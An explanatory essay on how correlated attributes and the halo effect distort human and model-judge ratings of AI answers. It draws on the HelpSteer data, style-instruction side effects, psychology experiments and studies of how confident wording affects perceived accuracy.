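The correlation between correctness and helpfulness gives a variance inflation factor of about 3.7 in HelpSteer and 9 in HelpSteer2. An analyst would therefore need about nine times as much data to estimate their separate effects on preference with HelpSteer2's correlation as with none, if the estimates are to be equally precise. Some of the correlation arises because the two attributes overlap in meaning. HelpSteer defines correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, and an answer with all the pertinent facts already has most of what it needs to be helpful.

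The differences between the columns show that the correlation between two attributes can change from one collection of texts and ratings to another. Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness, probably because nearly all the newer answers were coherent (they averaged 3.64 out of 4), which left little variation in coherence to correlate with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor because factual accuracy matters more once coherence is no longer in doubt. Less random error in the ratings may also have contributed, since random error lowers correlations. HelpSteer used one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 kept the three ratings that agreed best.

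Wang and colleagues conclude that the newer raters were less influenced by verbosity. That may be true, but the answers had also tripled in length, from an average of 497 characters to 1,493. More detail can make a terse answer much more useful while adding little to a long one, so the correlation could have fallen even if raters judged exactly as before.

In the first dataset, how important an attribute appears depends on which other attributes the analyst includes in the regression. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Squaring the correlation for correctness shows that it would explain 72.7% alone, so the other three add only about 0.3 points. Coherence would explain 40% alone, but it adds at most about 0.3 points once correctness is included.

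Neither figure is the effect of coherence. The 40% also includes the effects of other qualities that coherent answers tend to have, such as factual accuracy. The near-zero figure may leave out part of the effect of coherence, because a rater who can't follow a muddled explanation may mark it as incorrect.

Attributes rise together partly because good answers tend to be good in several ways. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a 2025 paper on combining preferences with attribute ratings, explicitly assumes this. Easy questions could have a similar effect, since most models answer them correctly and helpfully. HelpSteer's correlations pool answers to many questions, so they include any such effect. A preference compares two answers to the same question, which removes it. The correlation between attribute differences within pairs, which Kobalczyk and van der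 Schaar controlled in their experiment, could therefore be lower than HelpSteer's published figures.

### Asking a model for one attribute

If a dataset lacks short answers that sound expert, a researcher can ask a language model to write some. This helps only if the instruction changes one attribute without changing the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) calculates how much data it takes to tell which of two correlated features has the larger effect. If an experimenter sets one feature and the other follows it as closely as before, the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the correlation. This factor is about 14 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0.63. If the other feature no longer follows, the original correlation does not affect the number of observations needed.

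Asking a model for one style often changes other attributes of its replies. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. An early version, which appeared in January as *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, tested 12 adjectives that researchers commonly put in chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "empathetic", "concise" and "expert". Three models answered opening messages both with an instruction to be, say, concise and with no style instruction. A model judge then compared the two replies on each of the 12 traits. The study covered 12,200 messages.

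If an instruction does not affect a trait, the judge should rate the instructed reply higher on that trait than the neutral one about half the time. When the instruction was to be concise, the judge found the instructed reply more expert only 25.6% of the time.

The obvious explanation is length, since a shorter reply has less room to display knowledge. The January prompts did not control length. The later version told models to answer in about as many words as their neutral replies, so it dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from the list. The result for concision therefore has no length-matched counterpart, and it is unclear what one would look like. A reply that packs more into the same number of words is concise in a sense, but it would probably seem more expert.

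Other side effects remained when length was matched. Across eight models, 13 adjectives and two kinds of conversation, the win rate of an unrequested trait differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The difference was at least 10 points in about 59% of the combinations of instruction and trait. In everyday conversations, the instruction to be "friendly" made replies seem less professional for six of the eight models. Cho and colleagues also used a numerical representation of each adjective to measure how similar the adjectives are in meaning. That similarity explained only about 13% of the variation in win rates. This suggests that most of the entanglement does not come from the meanings of the words, although the measure is crude.

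Some effects also depended on which trait was requested. Asking for a helpful reply made it seem more outgoing in everyday conversation, but asking for an outgoing reply made it seem less helpful. A correlation could not show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

### Asking for both

If asking for concision suppresses expertise, one possible remedy is to ask for both. The January study tried this on five pairs of traits, with mixed results. Adding "expert" to the request for concision raised the win rate for expertise from 28.1% to 70.9%, but the win rate for concision fell from 81.2% to 48.2%, so the replies were no longer more concise than neutral ones. Both scores were almost the same as when the request was for expertise alone, so the models had in effect stopped following the instruction to be concise. But asking for "curious" and "empathetic" together raised the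 win rates for both.

The later version also found that the effects varied. When Llama 3.1 8B had to be curious but also informative, its win rate for curiosity fell from 87% to 67%. When Gemma 4 E4B had to be expert but also efficient, its win rate for expertise barely changed, from 60% to 61%. Over 16 combinations of model and type of conversation, naming the neglected trait improved it by an average of 28.5 points and lowered the original trait by 13.5. These averages describe difficult cases, because Cho and colleagues had selected the pairs whose side effects most strongly contradicted the similarity of the adjectives.

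The researchers also trained six of the models with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one set of replies over another. Training separated the two traits no better than prompting did. The neglected trait improved by 29.8 points, about as much as with the prompt, but the original trait fell by 26.9.

The wording of the replies suggests why some pairs are harder than others. Friendly replies from one Gemma model added words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and offers of further help. These additions also make a reply less restrained, which a judge may count against its professionalism. Toning them down made the replies more professional but less friendly. To keep both qualities, a model would need another way to express friendliness.

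Whether a researcher can separate two attributes by instructing a model therefore depends on the attributes and the model. A failed attempt shows only that one model, given one instruction, did not produce the intended combination of attributes. A human expert may still be able to write it.

Researchers can also use activation steering instead of an instruction. They alter a model's internal activity while it writes, typically by adding a pattern associated with the trait they want. They can also adjust the strength of the change, which is hard to do with words. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, most of them activation steering, and measured side effects on fluency, safety and skills such as mathematics. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering. On both Gemma 2 models, no activation method expressed the target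 concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall.

### Is the change in the text or in the judge?

A model judge supplied every trait score in Cho and colleagues' work, so some of the side effects may come from how the judge scored the replies. In the January version, the judge was Qwen3-8B, which had also written some of the replies. Its instructions allowed no ties, so if two replies showed equal expertise, it still had to name one as more expert and might have chosen the longer or more polished one.

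A halo effect could help explain why expertise, professionalism, informativeness and helpfulness tended to rise together. It does not explain well why friendly replies seemed less professional, because a good overall impression should raise both ratings. The judge could still have a narrower association, such as that warm people are less professional. The later version used a different and much larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and still found side effects, but two language models may well share such an association.

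Measuring text features, which are computed from the words on the page, avoids the problem. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, then used formulas to calculate reading difficulty from the length of sentences and words, and formality from the mix of parts of speech. A writer can change either without the other. But when the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, the text tended to become more formal too.

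Requests that went against the usual correlation were also harder to satisfy. The researchers scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the requested and actual results. The median distance was 0.404 for requests such as "harder and more formal" and 0.535 for requests such as "harder but less formal". These distances come from formulas rather than judges' impressions, so at least some entanglement is in the text itself. This method can't show whether concise replies really contain less expertise, because no comparable formula measures expertise.

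Chang and colleagues also tried to remove the entanglement. Adding an instruction to leave everything else unchanged did not work. On a task involving only difficulty and formality, choosing the best of 128 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.210, which shows that the model could write better versions but rarely did. Training the model directly to minimize the error lowered it to 0.119.

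After that training, requests that went against the usual correlation no longer caused more side effects than requests that followed it. The gap between the two, with side effects measured as a proportion of the total change in the text, fell from 0.114 to 0.005. Nearly all of that narrowing came from an increase in side effects for requests that followed the correlation, from 0.216 to 0.322. For requests that went against it, side effects barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317. Some of the increase may only reflect that the model stopped returning texts unchanged. It had done so in 13% of cases before training, and an unchanged text counts as having no side effects.

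## How an overall impression spreads across separate ratings

A formula can measure reading difficulty, but researchers usually need raters to judge how correct or helpful an answer is. A rater who likes an answer may give it high marks on every attribute, so the ratings rise together even if the attributes themselves don't. Psychologists have studied this halo effect for over a century, mostly in ratings of people.

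Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, named the effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). In one of his cases, a single judge rated 137 aviation cadets on the US Army's scale. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that the judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.51 with those for physique. When eight judges rated the same men, ratings for general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with those for flying ability, a much more specialised skill.

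Thorndike concluded that raters tended to form a general view of each man as "rather good or rather inferior", which influenced how they judged his separate qualities. The correlation of 0.51 between ratings of intelligence and physique looks too high, but it doesn't prove his conclusion, because the more intelligent cadets may also have been somewhat fitter.

### One instructor, warm or cold

An experiment can show halo more directly by changing the overall impression and keeping the other qualities the same. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a noticeable accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him act cold and say he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

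The students then rated him on eight-point scales. Those who saw the warm version liked him much more, with an average of 5.48 against 3.18. Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but a large majority of the cold group found it irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more when he was acting warm, which would have actually improved his appearance. Nisbett and Wilson therefore showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. A silent video can't rule out a change in accent, so the accent result is less secure.

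Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In earlier experiments, people who saw only a photograph guessed that attractive strangers had better personalities. They had little other information, so they may just have applied a general belief that attractive people are nice. The strong form changes judgments that people have enough information to make independently, such as the students' ratings of the instructor's appearance.

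Both the weak and the strong form can affect ratings of text. In the weak form, a rater who cannot check the dose in a medical answer may guess that it is right because the writing is clear. In the strong form, a pharmacist who can check the dose still gives a correct answer a lower mark for accuracy because it is clumsily written. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that is close to the strong form. Male students had the whole essay in front of them, but still gave it higher marks if they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor.

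We can't infer from the instructor experiment how much halo to expect in ratings of correctness, because its raters judged how appealing an accent was. An accent may really be more grating in someone unpleasant, but whether a dose is correct doesn't depend on how the rater feels. Researchers have since run closer tests by changing how assertive a written answer sounds.

The students were also poor judges of their own ratings. When the researchers asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the instructor had influenced their other ratings, most said it had not. Another 56 answered the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They seem to have had it backwards, since the experiment had changed his manner. (Nisbett and Wilson allow that they could have been partly right, if the traits were unattractive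 to begin with.)

A preference can cause a rating, which makes it harder to show that a single attribute caused the preference. Suppose a rater prefers an answer for its friendly tone and therefore gives it a high mark for accuracy. In such data, accuracy ratings will predict preferences even if accuracy played no part in the choice. The rater may also sincerely name accuracy as the reason for the choice.

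### True and illusory halo

*Ubiquitous Halo*, a 1981 review by the psychologist William Cooper, is the usual source for the distinction between true and illusory halo. True halo is the correlation between the qualities themselves, and illusory halo is the correlation that the rater adds. The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 could include both.

A simple model shows why the correlation between two ratings cannot separate them. Suppose a rater's scores for two attributes of an answer are

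A = T_A + h + e_A and B = T_B + h + e_B.

Here T_A and T_B are the true levels of the attributes, each with a variance of 1, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The overall impression *h* raises or lowers both scores together and has variance H. The terms e_A and e_B are random errors, each with variance E. If the impression and the errors are unrelated to the attributes and to one another, then

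correlation between ratings = (ρ + H) / (1 + H + E).

Very different situations can give the same result:

| True correlation (ρ) | Variance of overall impression (H) | Variance of random error (E) | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A researcher who has only the ratings sees a correlation of 0.6 in every row. In the last row, the attributes themselves are more closely correlated than their ratings, because random error lowers the correlation between ratings.

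Raters with different tastes can also produce a correlation without any halo effect. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both raters will give correlated scores for likability and looks, even though neither let one judgment affect the other.

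In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds showed people sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo, the actual correlation between the qualities being rated. The correlations between the ratings changed only a little, and only extreme differences between the tapes changed them reliably. If raters of AI answers behave similarly, we can learn little about how often correctness and helpfulness go together in the answers from a high correlation between their ratings.

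### Removing what other raters agree on

When many raters score the same texts, as they often do, researchers can look for illusory halo in another way. They use all the scores to estimate how good each text is, then predict each rater's scores for it. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a rater's residuals for grammar and argument tend to be both high on some essays and both low on others, that rater may be reporting an overall impression that the others don't share.

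Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this method to audit 12 model judges. The audit was pre-registered, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on five competencies worth up to 200 points apiece. The statistical model behind the predictions is a many-facet Rasch model. Leaving out a term for repeated scoring, it sets

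log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability of a score in category *k*, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the severity of the judge, δ is the difficulty of the competency and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching category *k*.

Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points for grammar and 120 for argument. If the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are +40. If a judge's scores often differ from the predictions in the same direction for both qualities, that judge's residuals will be positively correlated. Scores of 160 and 80 would lower the correlation, because the residuals would be +40 and −40.

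The residual correlation was 0.264 when averaged over pairs of competencies and then over judges. It ranged from 0.15 for the two judges with the least halo to 0.49 for the judge with the most. The judges' raw correlations were higher, between 0.48 and 0.79, and Sunkavalli attributes most of that to real links between the competencies.

Removing the consensus helps, but residual correlations can still miss some illusory halo and can also appear without it. If polished prose impresses every rater, its influence becomes part of the essay's estimated quality and disappears from the residuals. The model also gives each essay only one overall quality. If grammar and vocabulary are more closely related to each other than to argument, their residuals can correlate even for a rater with no halo. The football player would have correlated residuals too, because his tastes differ from the consensus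 in a consistent way.

### Why the human comparison reversed

Whether 0.264 is high depends on the same figure for trained human raters. The Brazilian data didn't identify individual human raters, so the pre-registered comparison used two sets of English essays from another collection, ASAP, each scored by two trained people. Their residual correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and were 0.26 on the other, or 0.148 when pooled. The judges' average was therefore 0.116 higher, just above the 0.10 threshold that Sunkavalli had set in advance.

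In this comparison, the essays, the language and the scoring rubric differed as well as the type of rater. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed the judges' and humans' scores together.

| Comparison | Model judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Brazilian essays, humans on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
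| Both on English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set, and only two judges on set 8 exceeded the less halo-prone one.

The human raters' figures rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59. They rose because the estimate of what each essay deserved had changed, not because the raters, who were the same people, had become more prone to halo. When the estimate uses only two people's scores, each person contributes about half of it, so much of each person's overall impression counts as the quality of the essay. With 11 model judges added, each person contributes about a thirteenth, so more of the impression is left in the residuals.

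The judges may also have pulled the estimate towards scores that models tend to agree on. A human who correctly saw that an essay was better than the models rated it would then give it scores above the prediction on every trait, and the method would count this as halo. So the reversed result doesn't show that trained people have more halo than models. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and notes that the second comparison was not pre-registered and might never have been run if the first had gone the other way.

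In *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt had already argued that researchers had not separated true from illusory halo, and that the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. The audit supports their caution about comparing levels of halo between studies. Comparing the same raters on the same texts under two procedures is safer, because most of the true halo is then the same under both.

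### Can raters keep attributes apart?

Groups of people rating the same texts can differ greatly in how closely their scores for separate criteria match. The SummEval benchmark contains 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowd workers for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the article. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, measured how closely each group's scores for one criterion matched its scores for another, using a statistic that is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for chance agreement. The average was 0.45 for the crowd workers and 0.05 for the experts. Two model judges, which scored each criterion in a separate prompt, averaged 0.10 and 0.06.

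Both groups read the same summaries, so true halo cannot explain the difference between them. But the statistic also falls when one criterion receives higher marks overall. The experts' median rating for fluency was the maximum of 5 for 86% of the summaries, whereas the crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion. The experts may therefore seem better at separating the criteria partly because they rated nearly every summary as fluent.

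The average also doesn't show which criteria go together. The experts' scores for coherence tended to match those for relevance (0.52), and their scores for consistency tended to match those for fluency (0.43). For one of the models, Gemma 3, coherence scores instead matched fluency scores most closely (0.53), while the experts' figure for that pair was −0.17. A judge can therefore resemble experts in its average halo while linking different attributes. The choice of human baseline also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one model judge's scores on SummEval correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

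For *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) asked annotators to rate sentences that computers had generated from graphs of their intended meaning. The annotators rated fluency before seeing the graph, then saw it and rated adequacy, which is how accurately the sentence expresses the graph's meaning. The two ratings correlated at 0.68 in a pilot and 0.58 in the main study of 100 graphs. Manning and colleagues conclude that annotators could judge the two separately.

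A correlation of 0.58 sounds well short of 1, but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Their ratings correlated at an average of 0.51 for fluency and 0.65 for adequacy. The standard correction for random error divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of these reliabilities:

0.58 / √(0.51 × 0.65) ≈ 1.0.

The same calculation gives about 0.94 for the pilot. Taken at face value, this means fluency and adequacy could have been almost the same attribute, with random error causing most of the difference between their ratings. But the correction assumes that an annotator's errors on the two scales are unrelated. Halo would make those errors correlated and the corrected figure too high. So the 0.58 alone doesn't show that the annotators kept the two attributes apart. It could come from two nearly identical attributes and no halo, or from two fairly distinct attributes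 and a good deal of halo.

The systems' average scores are better evidence of whether annotators judged fluency and adequacy separately. A rule-based system, designed to avoid inventing or dropping information, scored 37 out of 100 for fluency and 54 for adequacy. That is a gap of 17 points, while the gap for each of the other four systems was at most 6. Annotators also marked information as missing from only 17.5% of its sentences, compared with 34.5% to 47% for the others. If annotators had reported one overall impression twice, they would have scored its clumsy sentences about as low for adequacy as for fluency.

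Low correlations between criteria can suggest that raters judged them separately, but careless ratings also correlate weakly, so low correlations mean little without a measure of how well raters agree on each criterion. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), for example, found that most pairs of human-rated criteria correlated below 0.5 across six kinds of text generation. For image captions, thoroughness and correctness correlated at 0.41.

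### Rating one attribute at a time

The most direct way to prevent halo is to hide whatever creates the impression. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowd workers rated how natural a sentence sounded without seeing the data it was meant to express, so content errors they didn't know about could hardly lower the rating. Similarly, when Nisbett and Wilson showed their video without sound, the difference in ratings of the instructor's appearance almost vanished.

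Hiding an answer's wording from fact-checkers is harder. A researcher could extract the factual claims from each answer and rewrite them all in the same plain style for the fact-checkers to assess. That would keep the original style from influencing the accuracy ratings, as long as the rewriting didn't change the claims.

Asking about one attribute at a time is easier, at least with models. When a model judge scores everything in one response, its earlier scores can influence the later ones, and separate calls prevent this. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score 125 Brazilian essays both ways. Separate calls reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. Since the essays were the same, this was probably a reduction in illusory halo. Each judge still read the whole essay, so good grammar could still raise its score for the argument.

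Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. A judge's score for the argument might no longer be influenced by the grammar and still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with cheaper classifiers on nine sets of human-labelled texts. Its main conclusions about accuracy and shared errors were the same whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or a whole rubric at once. The study didn't measure halo, so judging criteria separately may still have reduced it.

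### Using different raters

Researchers can also assign one rater to correctness and another to clarity. In the invented example with a true correlation of 0.2 and a strong overall impression, a single rater's scores correlated at 0.6. With two raters whose impressions are unrelated, the correlation would be 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, which is below the true value because each rater's impression acts as random error. If the two impressions correlated at 0.5, the correlation between the scores would be (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35.

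This remedy therefore removes illusory halo specific to one rater but not halo that raters share. It would not have helped much with the Belgian instructor, because his cold manner would have put off both the student rating his appearance and the one rating his accent.

Model judges may be less independent of one another than people are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. These were classification errors rather than halo effects, but they suggest that giving each attribute to a different model does not guarantee independent impressions.

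### Ranking each dimension separately

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, proposed keeping a separate ranking for each attribute. They had GPT-4 write 12 types of answer to 40 general questions, varying the length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. They then checked and edited the answers by hand. Raters compared the answers in pairs, and the results went into Elo ratings, which chess players use. An answer's expected share of wins against another is

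1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where *d* is its lead in rating points. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of score.

When GPT-4 ranked answers on overall quality, answers with several major factual errors scored higher (861) than answers with no factual errors but bad grammar (771). When it judged accuracy alone, the order reversed, and the factually wrong answers scored 794 while the ungrammatical ones scored 1018. Ranking accuracy separately kept the penalty for bad grammar from outweighing factual accuracy.

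GPT-4 still penalized bad grammar somewhat when it ranked answers by accuracy. Neither the well-written nor the ungrammatical answers contained factual errors, but the well-written ones scored 1200, 182 points higher, so GPT-4 would be expected to call them more accurate about 74% of the time. Part of this gap may be justified, because bad grammar can make a claim unclear and Wu and Aji's definition of accuracy included logical consistency. But the gap grew to 373 points, an expected win rate of about 90%, when GPT-4 rated accuracy, helpfulness and language in one response. The texts were identical, so the extra 191 points came from asking the questions together.

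A separate ranking doesn't reduce halo by itself. It keeps language scores from being added to accuracy scores, but the accuracy scores may already reflect an impression of the language. It was asking GPT-4 separate questions that reduced illusory halo. None of these remedies reduces true halo, nor should they, because the attributes really do occur together in the texts. Separating them requires different texts.

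Wu and Aji found no significant improvement among crowd workers. Even when asked specifically about accuracy, the workers rated short answers with several major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963). But they rated all three dimensions on one screen, so the study did not test the effect of asking about each one separately. The workers also seem to have checked few facts. A rater who doesn't know whether a claim is true has to judge its accuracy from something else, such as how the answer sounds, even when accuracy is a separate question.

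## Text features and the qualities readers perceive

A rater who can't check whether the dose in an answer is correct can still see that the answer gives an exact figure, names a source and doesn't hedge. Psychologists often describe judgments based on such features with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1940s and 1950s. In this model, a person infers something they can't observe directly, such as whether an answer is accurate, from cues they can observe. Some cues are much more informative than others. For example, a person can judge a banana's ripeness from its colour but not from its sticker.

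Text features such as length, hedging and bullet points lead a reader to see an answer as accurate, thorough or clear, and these perceived qualities lead to a rating. Several features can contribute to one perceived quality, and each of those features may also contribute to others.

Raters may prefer answers that seem informative and also prefer longer answers, because length can make an answer seem informative. How informative an answer seems is then a mediator of length's effect on preference. A test for length bias should therefore hold fixed the information an answer contains but not how informative it seems, because length might mislead raters through that impression.

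### When relying on a cue is a mistake

Each cue in the lens model has two weights. One describes how the cue relates to the truth, and the other describes how much the reader relies on it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the truth and the judgment as sums over the same cues X_j:

truth = Σ a_j X_j + error and judgment = Σ b_j X_j + error.

If the two errors are unrelated, the correlation between judgment and truth is

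r = G × R_e × R_s.

R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s measures how well they predict the reader's judgment. G is the correlation between the two predictions, so it is high when the reader's weights resemble the true ones.

Suppose that in a set of answers, specific detail correlates with accuracy at 0.6, while firm wording is unrelated to either. A reader's judgments of accuracy correlate at 0.3 with detail and 0.6 with firm wording. R_e is then 0.6, R_s is 0.67 and G is 0.45, so the judgments correlate with accuracy at only 0.18. If the judgments instead correlated at 0.6 with detail and 0.3 with firm wording, their correlation with accuracy would double to 0.36.

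Firm wording in these answers misleads this reader only because it doesn't indicate whether they are correct. If the writers hedged whenever they were unsure, relying on their wording would help. To show that raters are biased, a researcher therefore needs to know both that they respond to confidence and how well confidence tracks accuracy in the answers they rated.

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 judgment tasks, in which people predicted things such as the weather or a job candidate's success. Judgments correlated with the truth at 0.55 on average. G, which reflects how closely people's weights on the cues match the true ones, averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. A page of text has far more than three cues, and raters aren't given a list of them, so their weights may match the true ones even less closely.

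### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can refer to how sure the writer is, to the wording, or to how sure the writer seems to a reader. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) makes a similar distinction for speech. Actors spoke meaningless sentences while enacting emotions such as anger and fear. The researchers measured acoustic features, including pitch and loudness, and collected listeners' impressions of the voice and guesses about the emotion. Impressions of roughness and instability accounted for much of the variation in the guesses, but the acoustic measurements did not explain those impressions well. A count of hedging words may similarly miss much of what makes an answer seem confident.

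Each meaning of the word gives a different causal claim, which needs a different experiment:

| What "confidence" refers to | Possible experiment | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's certainty | Let half the writers consult a reference book first | The answers may become more accurate |
| The wording | Replace "probably" with "certainly" | Readers may infer that the writer is an expert |
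| The reader's impression | Tell half the readers that this writer never hedges | Readers may trust the writer less in general |

A reward model receives only the text, so a writer's certainty can affect its score only through what the writer puts on the page.

*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) defines separate average treatment effects for the writer and the reader. One example is whether politeness gets a complaint answered sooner. The writer's effect is the change in response time if people were told to write politely. The reader's effect is the change if the person handling the complaint perceived it as polite. The two effects are equal if readers perceive politeness exactly when writers intend it, the text accounts for everything that influences both the perception and the response time, and there is overlap, meaning that complaints alike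 in other respects could be perceived as either polite or not.

Overlap here is a condition on readers' perceptions rather than on the texts. Whatever else a reader perceives in a complaint, it must be possible for them to see it as either polite or impolite. A halo effect can break this condition even when the texts themselves vary freely. If raters who find an answer confident nearly always find it competent too, their ratings include few cases that separate the two impressions.

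Researchers rarely observe what the writer intended or what readers perceived. They usually label texts with a word list or a trained classifier, and Pryzant and colleagues prove that wrong labels shrink the estimated effect. Poor enough labels could hide even a strong response to a perceived quality. Suppose 10% of the complaints labelled polite don't seem polite to readers, and 20% of those labelled impolite do. If perceived politeness has the same effect in every complaint, the estimate will be 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 70% of that effect, so a true effect of ten points would be estimated as seven. This result assumes that the analyst has also adjusted for everything else in the text that matters.

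A language model's wording often doesn't match its internal state. One measure of a model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer among the available options. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this probability with the confidence that models reported on a scale from 0 to 10. Across questions, the two had an average correlation of only 0.135 over the 30 models tested, partly because many models report nearly the same high number every time.

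Readers rely mostly on wording. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) found that the perceived assertiveness of a model's explanations closely tracked an automatic measure of assertive language, but only weakly tracked the model's internal certainty. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2020) found a smaller gap in people's online discussions, where hedging was more strongly related to whether readers thought a commenter was sharing an opinion than to whether the commenter meant to (0.15 standard deviations against 0.09).

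### Several cues, one impression

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on trust in language models that changed two cues at once. In the experiment, 179 people read a model's answers to difficult questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also came in three lengths. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

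More certain wording and longer explanations each made people think an answer was more likely to be correct. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that a reader rated the correct one more likely to be right was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

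The longer versions added reasons as well as words, and an expert might have used those reasons better than these readers, most of whom knew little about the subjects. Still, the result shows that an explanation can make a text seem more accurate to readers without helping them judge how accurate it is.

Expressions of certainty could still be useful, though. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the data using only the ratings of answers whose wording roughly matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the models' ordinary explanations. It was reasonable for readers to rely on wording, and their judgments were more accurate when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

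### Hidden instructions to sound sure

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone changes how many errors raters notice. Five language models wrote product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, either normally or with one of four hidden style instructions. The instructions were to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic; to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable; to use simple language; or to use complex language.

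The study covered 1,500 outputs and used three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked several kinds of error, and the third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because an instruction about tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the authors checked 300 examples themselves. The table gives the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

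| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked far fewer errors than the authors in every condition, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. Crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious answers, where the authors marked the fewest.

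Some of the change in the shortfall is arithmetic, because people who miss a fixed proportion of errors miss more in texts that contain more. With no instruction, crowdworkers marked errors in about a fifth as many outputs as the authors did. At the same ratio, they would have marked 2.6% of the cautious answers and 5.2% of the assertive ones. They actually marked 7.1% and 2.2%, so the proportion they missed must have changed with the instruction.

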